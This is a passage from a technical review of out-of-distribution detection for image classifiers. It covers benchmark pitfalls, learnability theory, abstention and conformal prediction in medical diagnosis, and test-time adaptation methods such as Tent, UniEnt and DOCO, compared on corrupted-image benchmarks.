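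Tuning was harmless when it could change very little about the detector. Lee and Kang chose a single constant using the separate dataset that OpenOOD provides, and the AUROC on the test sets didn't overstate performance on either benchmark. A developer with a few outliers can therefore use them to adjust a setting, but a flexible detector that scores impressively needs to be tested on outliers from another source.

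### A trained class marked as an outlier

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a simpler mistake. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 33%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, on a test that treated memos as outliers. Memos were in both the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both, the AUROC for memos rose to 91%.

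He turned this into a test that auditors can run without retraining the network. If a simple classifier given the OOD labels separates the two groups almost perfectly, but the best unsupervised detector scores below 65%, the supposed outliers may have been part of the training data. In trials, the test flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

The check flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Balachandran had expected this because the pair is unusually hard even without a leak. Standard tests that take outliers from a separate dataset therefore seem free of this error. The risk is greater when a researcher builds a difficult test by relabelling some of the known classes.

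### Ink that a detector overlooks

Hard outliers can also go undetected because they *don't* resemble the features the classifier relies on. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* takes its name from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. For the paper, researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions, which are reddish, and tested 40 detectors on images with ink marks or colour charts that the training images lacked. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

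Recolouring the same charts also changed the results, so the colour itself mattered. In an experiment with chest X-rays, the effect depended on the classifier's task. Networks trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright, detected bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the team darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

Feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the colour was unlike a lesion's, compared with 1.5 points for methods that use the classifier's outputs or last features. The researchers think this is because colour mostly affects directions in which the training features already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to deviations in those directions. Removing five colour-sensitive directions, identified using the charts, narrowed the gap for ink.

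Despite their larger drop, feature-based methods weren't necessarily the worse choice. On colour charts unlike a lesion, 12 of the 17 still beat every output-based method. But a detector can score well on average and still often miss one kind of outlier. This kind matters in practice because the lesion classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink.

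### Outliers from ImageNet's own test set

Even ImageNet-OOD contains pictures that someone chose as examples of other classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* takes its outliers from the ImageNet validation set, which researchers normally use as the ID data. An earlier project, ReImageNet, checked the labels of all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 images without a label.

Two trained annotators judged each of those images separately, using a description by GPT-5.4, a reverse image search, the original label and pictures of easily confused classes. An image counted as an outlier only if it showed an identifiable object outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes and nothing from those classes. If the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they excluded the image unless all three agreed. They confirmed 655 outliers in 522 classes, found an ImageNet object in 962 images, and set aside 980 as ambiguous.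 One of the outliers is a Denison barb, a fish whose ImageNet label was "electric ray".

The lowest FPR95 of any tested combination of network and score was 51.2%. It came from SigLIP2-g, an image-text model, using NegLabel with extra names from both WordNet and GPT-5.4. With only the names from GPT-5.4, the FPR95 was 51.3%. Without any extra names, the best image-text result was 71.8%.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet did worse. Their best FPR95 was 64.4%, from a linear layer trained on the features of DINOv3-7B and scored with a variant of Mahalanobis++. EVA02-L was close behind at 65.0%, although its best FPR95 was only 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The small number of images doesn't explain this difference, since the margin of error is less than four points.

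These images are hard partly because they were selected from images that people had already mistaken for an ImageNet class. More than half show a close relative of the class they were originally labeled as. ImageNet's training images came from the same collection process and probably contain similar errors, so the classifiers may have learned from examples to call such a fish an electric ray.

The benchmark also separates two properties that OOD images usually share: coming from a different source than the ID data and belonging to none of the ID classes. Its images are OOD only in the second sense, so a detector of unusual photographs could reasonably accept them all, even though the classifier would mislabel every one.

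### Answers to a different question

Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that the problem lies not only in the test images but, more fundamentally, in standard detectors, which don't test whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, while logit-based methods measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Either measurement can be accurate and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the input is OOD, as when a cat-dog classifier confidently labels an aeroplane as a cat or a dog.

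A model can also be rightly uncertain about an image's label because several labels apply. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify such photographs in ImageNet. They found that even a large DINOv2 model pretrained on internet images was less certain about these than about other ImageNet photographs, so logit-based scores barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD.

Networks also often made the opposite error and were confident about outliers. Across 14 networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, detectors using logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of outliers on average at the usual threshold.

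Two of their other examples are weaker than they look. Logit-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" pictures in Textures, but *In or Out?* found that these often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. In a language test, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another had an FPR95 above 95% on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its pairs would be correct if OOD is defined by class.

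### Missing information and unused information

Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for networks trained on ImageNet to find out how much a better score could help. They trained a linear classifier on features from both ImageNet and the outlier dataset, then tested it on other images from the same two datasets. A real detector wouldn't have those outliers in advance. When even the oracle couldn't separate an outlier from ID images, they attributed the error to *indistinguishable features*, meaning that the network had never learned the necessary difference.

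Other errors came from *irrelevant features*. A network may represent the right difference, but the Mahalanobis distance also includes many directions that are no help with the outliers at hand. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the best detection. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. With $A$ for AUROC, they split the total error into three parts:

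$$1-A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose the ordinary Mahalanobis detector scores 75%, the version with selected directions 86% and the oracle 92%. Of the 25 points of error, 8 come from indistinguishable features, 11 from irrelevant ones and 6 from other causes.

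For vision transformers, selecting the right directions removed nearly all of the error that the oracle could avoid, but a developer can't select them without access to the outliers. The 32 best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the same network worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. ViM and similar methods choose directions from ID data alone, and they brought little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD with the transformers.

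The oracle doesn't set a true limit on performance, although Li and colleagues call its errors irreducible. It can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, and a curved one might separate more images. Its results can also be too optimistic, because it trains and tests on the same outlier dataset. Lee and Kang's linear classifier worked the same way, and it lost most of its advantage on a new dataset. Part of the gap between a real detector and the oracle may therefore reflect the oracle's ability to distinguish one dataset's images from another's. This matters less for ImageNet-OOD, whose images were collected in a similar way to the ID images.

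### How far pretraining helps

Larger networks trained on more data learned more of the relevant differences, but they improved slowly with scale. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD. Even the largest, a DINOv2 model pretrained on internet-scale data, had more than 5 points of error from indistinguishable features. The best of six standard scores was also well below the oracle at every size, so larger models didn't solve the problem of choosing directions. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, DINOv3-7B improved the best FPR95 by only 0.6 points over EVA02-L, despite being about 22 times the size.

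But Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection, and the improvement can be large. On NINCO, the best FPR95 was 59% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and 17% for EVA02-L. On ImageNet-OOD, the corresponding rates were 64% and 19%. However, EVA02-L was trained with labels on ImageNet-21k, the source of the ImageNet-OOD outliers, so its training data probably included many of those images.

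Familiarity with the outlier classes may not explain most of the gain. *In or Out?* tested whether pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more with NINCO classes that also appear in ImageNet-21k, and found no substantial difference. But the kind of pretraining made a big difference. Several networks pretrained like CLIP and then fine-tuned were among the most accurate classifiers in the study but surprisingly poor detectors.

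These results weaken the strongest form of Li and colleagues' argument. A detector that measures something other than whether an input is OOD can still be useful if the two usually coincide. Broad pretraining makes them coincide more often, but doesn't guarantee that they will for a new kind of outlier.

### When detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) address the more general question of whether any method can learn to detect OOD inputs from unlimited ID data and no outliers. They require a method to approach the lowest error that its type of detector can achieve, for every allowed combination of ID and OOD data, with an amount of training data fixed in advance.

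They prove that this is impossible if the ID and OOD data can overlap at all. For example, suppose ID values are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and half of all inputs during use are outliers. The outliers could lie between 3 and 4 or between 1 and 1.5, and the training data would be identical in both cases.

| Detector | Error if outliers lie at 3 to 4 | Error if outliers lie at 1 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
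| Accepts 0 to 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Accepts 0 to 2 except 1 to 1.5 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The best detector is different in each case, and nothing in the training data indicates which one applies. More training data can't help.

Even when ID data and outliers don't overlap, a detector can be too simple to separate them. Suppose ID values lie from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, and a detector can accept only one unbroken range. If the outliers are at 5, it should accept everything from 0 to 4. If they are at 2, that range includes every outlier, and the detector does better by accepting only one of the two ID groups. A detector that can accept two ranges handles this case but has the same problem with three ID groups with outliers between them. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for detectors of limited complexity on unlimited input spaces.

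Both examples break the requirement that, for any given ID data, one detector must be close to the best possible for *every* kind of outlier that might come with them. This requirement is met, for example, when the number of possible inputs is finite, ID and OOD data don't overlap, and the detectors can represent essentially any rule for accepting and rejecting inputs. A method can then memorise the training inputs and reject all others, because with enough data it will have seen nearly everything that is ID.

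Digital images are finite in number, so they could satisfy these conditions in principle. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training. A detector that only memorised those would reject every new photograph of a cat. Real detectors have to rely on assumptions about which unseen images count as similar to the training data, and the theorem doesn't establish which assumptions are right.

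Later theoretical results were somewhat more positive. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the theory to AUROC and identifies further conditions under which detection is learnable, but concludes that there may be no single method that works in every setting. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of training data required can differ from case to case. They also give algorithms for the learnable cases.

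The theory supports Li and colleagues' claim that ID data alone can't settle which inputs to reject. It also supports Tajwar and colleagues' suggestion of studying narrower problems, because limiting the possible outliers can let one detector work well on all of them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* shows how much this can help in practice. Giving SigLIP2-g the true names of the outlier classes cut its FPR95 from 51.2% to 6.0% without changing the model. A developer can list the likely outliers on a factory line, such as its other products, but nobody can write a complete list for a self-driving car.

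## 2020–2026: Acting on an alarm by refusing, handing over or adapting the model

An alarm doesn't make the classifier any better. Someone still has to decide what happens to the input. Suppose a camera system receives 10,000 images. Of these, 8,000 look like the training data, 1,500 show known classes in fog, and 500 show classes the model never learned. The classifier labels 60% of the foggy images correctly, and any label it gives an unknown class is wrong. Even with perfect detectors, the result depends on the policy:

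| Policy | Images left unanswered | Errors on foggy images | Errors on unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 600 | 500 |
| Flag every shift | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag only unknown classes | 500 | 600 | 0 |
| Flag unknown classes and adapt to fog, reaching 80% accuracy | 500 | 300 | 0 |

Flagging every shift avoids 1,100 errors but also withholds 900 correct answers. Most benchmarks reward flagging only unknown classes, which leaves a weak model to classify the foggy images. Reducing those errors without refusing to answer requires changing the model. Training choices can also make the foggy images harder to classify. For example, Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy under covariate shift in Li and colleagues' test.

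### When refusing is enough

Refusing to answer, or abstention, is often the right response, especially if a person can take over. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on some kind of input, $e$ the cost of an error and $r$ the cost of a review. If reviewers are always right, handing the input over costs less on average when

$$(1-a)\,e > r$$

For the foggy images, this holds if an error costs more than 2.5 times as much as a review. Once adaptation has raised accuracy to 80%, an error has to cost more than five times as much as a review. The cost of a wrong cancer diagnosis is easily above both thresholds, while that of a wrong label in a photo album may be below both. Reviewers also need enough time. At 30 seconds per image, 2,000 images take nearly 17 hours and 500 take about four.

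Network operators face the same choice. Older tools for inspecting internet traffic put anything unfamiliar into an "other" category, but a classifier has no such category unless someone adds one. Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025), in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, compared detectors for internet traffic at different rejection rates. Raising the rate from 10% to 30% increased the true detection rate by up to 60%, while the false detection rate could rise by less than 10%. However, the operator has to handle the extra rejected traffic. The best detector also changed with the rejection rate, so it makes sense to set an acceptable rate before choosing a detector.

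### Abstention in cancer diagnosis

*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026) builds refusal into a medical system called TRUECAM. It identifies subtypes of lung cancer from whole-slide images, which are very large scans of tissue that software divides into small tiles. TRUECAM has three components:

- **A check on the input.** A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process limits how far the network can stretch or squash the differences between inputs, so that unfamiliar tissue is less likely to end up with the same features as familiar tissue. Its last layer becomes more uncertain as features move away from the training data.
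- **Removal of ambiguous tiles.** The system leaves out noisy parts of the slide, so they don't affect the diagnosis.
- **Conformal prediction.** The system returns a set of possible subtypes, built to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases.

Conformal prediction gives each slide a set of possible subtypes, using a score threshold chosen on labelled slides that the model didn't train on. If the target is 90%, a developer finds the threshold at which the set includes the true subtype for about 90% of those slides, then applies it to new ones. If there are only two possible subtypes and the set contains both, it gives no diagnosis, so a pathologist has to decide.

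The guarantee assumes that new slides come from the same source as the labelled ones. It does not cover a slide from an unfamiliar scanner or a disease outside the list, which is why the input check matters. It also holds only on average over slides, so a system that meets its 90% target overall can still do much worse on one group of patients. The study applied TRUECAM to a specialised classifier and several large general-purpose pathology models, using two major lung cancer datasets.

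### Alarms that come too late

A person can review a slide the next day, but a pilot or driver needs an alarm in time to act. *OOD-RL-Bench* measured the delay between a fault and its alarm in a simulated lunar lander. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step run, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

The detector with the best average AUROC (87%) predicts the lander's next state from its current state and action, then measures the error. It took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. A detector that summarises a short window of recent readings had an AUROC of 84% and took 49 steps. (A run without any alarm counted as 334 steps, so these averages include missed faults.)

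The slow detector raised alarms late because the researchers had set its threshold at the highest score seen in held-out normal runs. Many faulty steps scored higher than normal ones without reaching it. When a fault exaggerated the lander's movements, this detector had an AUROC of 93% and took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the faster one had an AUROC of 90% and took 27. For a handover, an alarm 270 steps earlier is worth the loss of three points of AUROC. A lower threshold would also have produced earlier alarms, but with more false ones. These figures come from one simulated task with 20 runs per fault, so the delays won't carry over directly to a real vehicle.

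### Catching errors instead of outliers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should catch the model's errors, whether or not the input is OOD. In the example with 10,000 images, a perfect monitor of this kind would flag the 600 foggy images that the classifier gets wrong and accept the 900 it gets right. It would also catch mistakes on ordinary images, which a perfect OOD detector would miss. If the classifier labels 95% of the ordinary images correctly, it makes 400 such mistakes.

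Their experiments showed that excellent OOD detection can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best OOD results isn't necessarily the best at catching errors. The MSP, for instance, often finds ordinary mistakes better than methods that beat it at detecting outliers.

Evaluating an error monitor is harder because it requires correct labels for the unusual inputs as well as the ordinary ones. A model can also get an answer right by luck. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't tell the developer what to do. Fog may require adapting the model, and a new class may require adding a label, but an ambiguous photograph may require neither. A system can therefore use two scores, one for likely errors and one for unknown classes, each with its own threshold.

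### Tent: adapting by becoming more confident

Test-time adaptation tries to reduce the errors on foggy images by updating a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. The best-known method is Tent, from a 2021 paper of that name by Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues. It changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the activity of each unit $h$:

$$\hat h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

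Normally, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training data, and training fixes $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Fog changes the typical activity of many units, so the old values no longer fit. Tent recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each new batch of images. It then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the average entropy of the predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

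which is low when the model strongly favours one class. Suppose a cat-dog classifier gives a foggy picture a 60% chance of being a dog. The entropy is 0.67, and raising the probability to 90% would reduce it to 0.33. Tent therefore makes the model more confident in whichever class is already ahead. This helps if the class in front is usually right, because the changes that make one foggy dog clearer to the model also help with others.

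Minimizing entropy alone can also produce a useless model, because a model that labels every picture "cat" with complete confidence has zero entropy. Later methods often add a term that encourages the average prediction over a batch to include many classes.

### Why unknown classes spoil it

Tent treats every input as a member of a known class. If the classifier gives an aeroplane a 60% chance of being a dog, Tent pushes that towards 90% too, whereas a detector needs the confidence to be low. The aeroplane also affects the other images in the batch, because they all share the same $\mu$, $\sigma$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) show in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* that the entropies of known and unknown images overlap heavily on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so skipping high-entropy inputs can't fully solve the problem.

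Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, explain another way in which Tent harms detection. Ignoring the bias term, the logit for class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \lVert w_k \rVert\,\lVert z(x) \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight vector for the class, $z(x)$ is the feature vector and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them. The class weights stay fixed during adaptation. The network can therefore gain confidence by turning the features towards the right class, or simply by making them longer. Zhao and colleagues found that feature lengths grew steadily during adaptation, for known and unknown images alike. This weakens a signal that confidence scores rely on, the shorter feature vectors of unfamiliar images.

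### UniEnt: opposite updates for likely outliers

UniEnt, which Gao, Zhang and Liu proposed in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), first sorts each batch into likely known and likely unknown images. It treats the classifier's weight vectors as typical examples of the classes and measures how far each image is from the nearest one:

$$d(x) = 1 - \max_k \cos\big(z(x), w_k\big)$$

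It then fits two Gaussians to these distances and assigns each image to one of them. The group with smaller distances, $B_{\text{in}}$, should contain the known classes, and the other, $B_{\text{out}}$, the unknown ones. The model adapts by minimising

$$\frac{1}{|B_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x \in B_{\text{in}}} H(p(x)) \;-\; \frac{\alpha_0}{|B_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x \in B_{\text{out}}} H(p(x)) \;-\; \alpha_1 H(\bar p)$$

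where $p(x)$ is the prediction for one image, $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the batch, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are weights. The first term makes the model more confident about likely known images, as in Tent. The second makes it less confident about likely outliers, much as Outlier Exposure does, except that the model picks the outliers itself. The last term discourages it from putting everything in a few classes.

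The sorting is the weak point. A foggy cat in the wrong group teaches the model to be unsure about cats, and an aeroplane in the wrong group has the same effect as in Tent. Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of sorting mixtures of corrupted known and unknown images. Even with a threshold chosen using the correct answers, the best method sorted 76% of images correctly when the known classes came from CIFAR-10, and only 61% when they came from TinyImageNet.

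### The benchmark of June 2026

In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off. Their known images came from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They used the highest severity. Half of every batch came from another dataset with the same corruptions. They restored the original model before each new kind of corruption.

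The comparison included three other methods that try to avoid bad updates. SoTTA learns only from images with confident predictions. OSTTA leaves out images on which the model becomes less confident as it adapts. SAR skips images with uncertain predictions or unstable gradients. Li and Shelhamer also tried a version of Tent that replaces the softmax with a separate probability for each class, so that all the probabilities can be low at once.

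| Method | Accuracy on known classes, with SVHN as outliers | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 77.0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 77.6% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Tent with separate probabilities | 85.1% | 83.0% | 81.4% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 81.5% |

Every method improved classification. SoTTA was the most accurate on known classes but the worst at detecting house numbers. Learning only from confident images does not protect against outliers that the model is already confident about. Using separate probabilities raised Tent's AUROC by 13 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but a developer has to retrain the last layer on labelled data before deployment.

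These accuracies assume the model answers every known image. Li and Shelhamer also tested each method with the entropy threshold that gave the best average of correct answers on known images and correct rejections of unknown ones. UniEnt, which had the best detection, then rejected 90% of house numbers, but the share of known images it accepted and labelled correctly fell from 85% to 65% because it refused many it would have labelled correctly. Tent correctly labelled 70% of known images and rejected 60% of house numbers.

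The results were much worse on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet, with corrupted ImageNet-O pictures as outliers. An unadapted ResNet-50 labelled 18.2% of known images correctly. OSTTA and UniEnt roughly doubled this, to 38.3% and 35.5%, while Tent reduced it to 5.6%. With or without adaptation, the AUROC was between 42% and 51%, so the model was useless as a detector. The test is unusually hard because ImageNet-O contains pictures chosen to fool detectors. A vision transformer adapted with SAR did better, with an accuracy of 54% and an AUROC of 69%.

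The ranking of methods also depended on the type of shift. With ImageNet-R's artistic pictures as the known images, SoTTA had an AUROC of 78%, by far the best in the comparison, and UniEnt had 39%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures with house numbers as outliers, SoTTA was the worst of the methods compared and UniEnt the best. A developer who has tested a method only on artificial corruption therefore can't reliably predict how it will handle a change of style.

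### Other methods from 2026

Zhao and colleagues' method, ROSETTA, replaces UniEnt's entropy increase with two terms. For likely known images, it reduces the angle between the features and the average features of the predicted class. For likely outliers, it directly shortens the features. It keeps Tent's entropy term but lets the network become more confident without lengthening its features. With corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures as known images and house numbers as outliers, ROSETTA had an AUROC of 93.8% and UniEnt had 92.3%, at the same accuracy.

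That advantage disappeared in a later comparison. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on the same pair of datasets and measured 85.1% for ROSETTA and 92.2% for UniEnt. Their method, UAPA, reached 96.2%. It sorts images by combining the distance to the nearest class with a measure of how little evidence the logits give for any class. It computes the distance with a frozen copy of the original model, so adaptation can't gradually distort it.

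UAPA was much worse at detecting outliers on corrupted TinyImageNet images. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 67.5%, compared with 61.8% for UniEnt and 48.1% without adaptation. With a vision transformer, UAPA's AUROC was only 52.9%.

Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, avoid training on likely outliers at all. Their method, DOCO, leaves the weights of a vision transformer unchanged and learns eight extra vectors, called prompts, that it feeds in with each image. It trains the prompts to make the features of likely known images match those of the original training data on average:

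$$\lVert \hat\mu - \mu_S \rVert_2 + \lVert \hat\sigma - \sigma_S \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current features, and $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the stored values for 300 training images. But a batch may contain only cats and dogs, and forcing its average to match that of 1,000 classes would distort the features. DOCO therefore also penalises changes in how similar the images are to one another. It then applies the new prompts to the likely outliers in the same batch before scoring them. If the prompts have removed the effect of the fog, anything still unusual about an image is more likely to be its class.

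The table gives ImageNet-C averages over 15 kinds of corruption and six sets of outliers. The model kept adapting from one corruption to the next.

| Method | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC, energy score |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 49.8% | 68.0% |
| Tent | 22.4% | 50.9% |
| UniEnt | 57.8% | 77.0% |
| DOCO | 61.5% | 82.7% |

Tent's average accuracy combines very different results for different types of outlier. Its accuracy was 55.3%, better than without adaptation, when the outliers were new classes similar to ImageNet's, but only 3.8% when they were textures. Li and Shelhamer also found that outliers resembling the known classes reduced accuracy less. Such outliers are harder to detect, but adapting to a foggy image of an unknown class, such as a bicycle, may still help the model handle fog.

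All these tests used many more outliers than most deployments would see, usually half of the images. UniEnt and DOCO always divide a batch into two groups, even if it contains no unknown classes, so some known images are likely to end up in the wrong group. In Li and Shelhamer's test on CIFAR-10-C without outliers, UniEnt's accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 87.9% for Tent. In the example with 10,000 images, only 5% show unknown classes, so such mistakes could matter more than the outliers themselves. They should do less damage in DOCO, which doesn't train on the likely outliers.

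### Drift and forgetting

Adaptation can fail even when every image belongs to a known class. Each update starts from the model that the last one produced, so mistakes can accumulate, a problem called drift. When Li and Shelhamer had Tent adapt to one ImageNet-C corruption after another, with no outliers in the data, its accuracy was 9.6%, about half that of the unadapted model. In Yang and colleagues' tests with a vision transformer, Tent raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 49.8% to 58.1% but reduced it from 16.2% to 0.8% on LAION-C, a harder collection of distortions.

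Resetting the model helps to contain drift and may explain why two of the studies disagree. In Li and Shelhamer's test with house numbers, Tent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 81.7% to 85.3%. In Zhao and colleagues' version, it reduced accuracy from 81.7% to 79.4%, but Li and Shelhamer had restored the original model for each corruption. Deployment data does not mark when a corruption such as fog ends, so a developer would have to choose when to reset the model.

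A model that adapts to fog may get worse on clear images, which is called forgetting. To limit this, EATA penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the original task, and CoTTA sometimes resets randomly chosen weights to their original values. Such safeguards can also reduce the benefit of adapting. In the comparison with DOCO, CoTTA's accuracy was 49.5%, almost the same as with no adaptation.

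Adaptation also makes the alarm less reliable, because a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images before deployment may accept a very different share once the features and logits have changed. A developer can guard against this by keeping the original model, checking the adapted one regularly on a fixed set of labelled images, and restoring the original if accuracy or the false alarm rate gets worse. These checks catch forgetting, but the developer can't tell from clear images whether the model is still improving in fog.

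### Learning from unlabelled deployment data

A slower approach is to collect the images a system receives and retrain the detector later, which allows the developer to test the new version before using it. Such a collection contains real outliers, but nobody has marked them. It therefore falls between the supervised and unsupervised detectors in this report. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers, its distribution is

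$$p_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}} + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Zheng and colleagues' experiment with the Bixby assistant showed that treating the whole unlabelled collection as outliers can be disastrous. WOODS, from *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022), avoids this by training the detector to reject as much of the collection as possible under two constraints. The detector may reject only a small share of the labelled ID images, such as 5%, and the classifier has to remain accurate.

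Suppose the collection has 9,500 ordinary images and 500 from unknown classes. The detector can reject roughly 475 of the ordinary images before it exceeds the 5% limit. To reject more images, it has to learn what distinguishes the 500 outliers.

This reasoning fails if 1,500 of the images show known classes in fog and the labelled images are all clear. The limit doesn't protect the foggy images, so WOODS can meet its goal by rejecting them along with the unknown classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a method called SCONE. Like WOODS, SCONE sets a boundary between accepted and rejected images, here using their energy, but it also requires the labelled images to lie on the accepted side by a fixed margin. Foggy images of the same classes have features similar to those of the clear ones, so they tend to move in the same direction and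 end up on the accepted side too. This isn't guaranteed for heavy fog, which may make a known object look no more familiar than an unknown one.

SAL, from *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024), first picks out likely outliers and then trains on them. For each unlabelled image, it takes the classifier's predicted label as correct and computes the gradient, which describes how training on that image would change the weights. It subtracts the average gradient $\bar g$ of the labelled ID images and finds the direction $v$ in which the differences are largest overall. The score of image $i$, with gradient $g_i$, is

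$$s_i = \langle g_i - \bar g,\, v\rangle^2$$

SAL treats images with high scores as outliers and trains a binary classifier to separate them from the labelled ID images. Du and colleagues prove limits on the errors in both steps, assuming, among other things, that the unlabelled collection differs enough from the ID data. A collection with a few outliers among thousands of foggy images might not meet that condition, since the fog could cause the largest differences.

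### Adding the new class

None of these methods can label an object from an unknown class. Adaptation may help a model recognise cars in fog, but it can't add a "scooter" class. To add one, someone has to look at the rejected images and label them. Some will be false alarms, since outliers are rare in most data streams, but a correct label for a foggy car is still useful for training.

*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) builds a system around this cycle. Its detector, ORE, starts with 20 kinds of object and marks unfamiliar ones as "unknown". People then label another 20 kinds, the detector learns them, and the cycle repeats until it recognizes 80. Outliers in one round become known classes in the next, so the thresholds and any stored class averages have to change too.

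Training only on the new classes would make the network forget the old ones, because both rely on the same weights. ORE therefore keeps a small, balanced set of examples from every class and fine-tunes on them after each round. This reduces the forgetting, but the developer must keep some of the original data, which hospital privacy rules may forbid. A labelled new class also has to be useful for the task. If the 500 unknown images in the example show 400 different things, most of those things will be too rare to learn, and the system will still need to refuse them.
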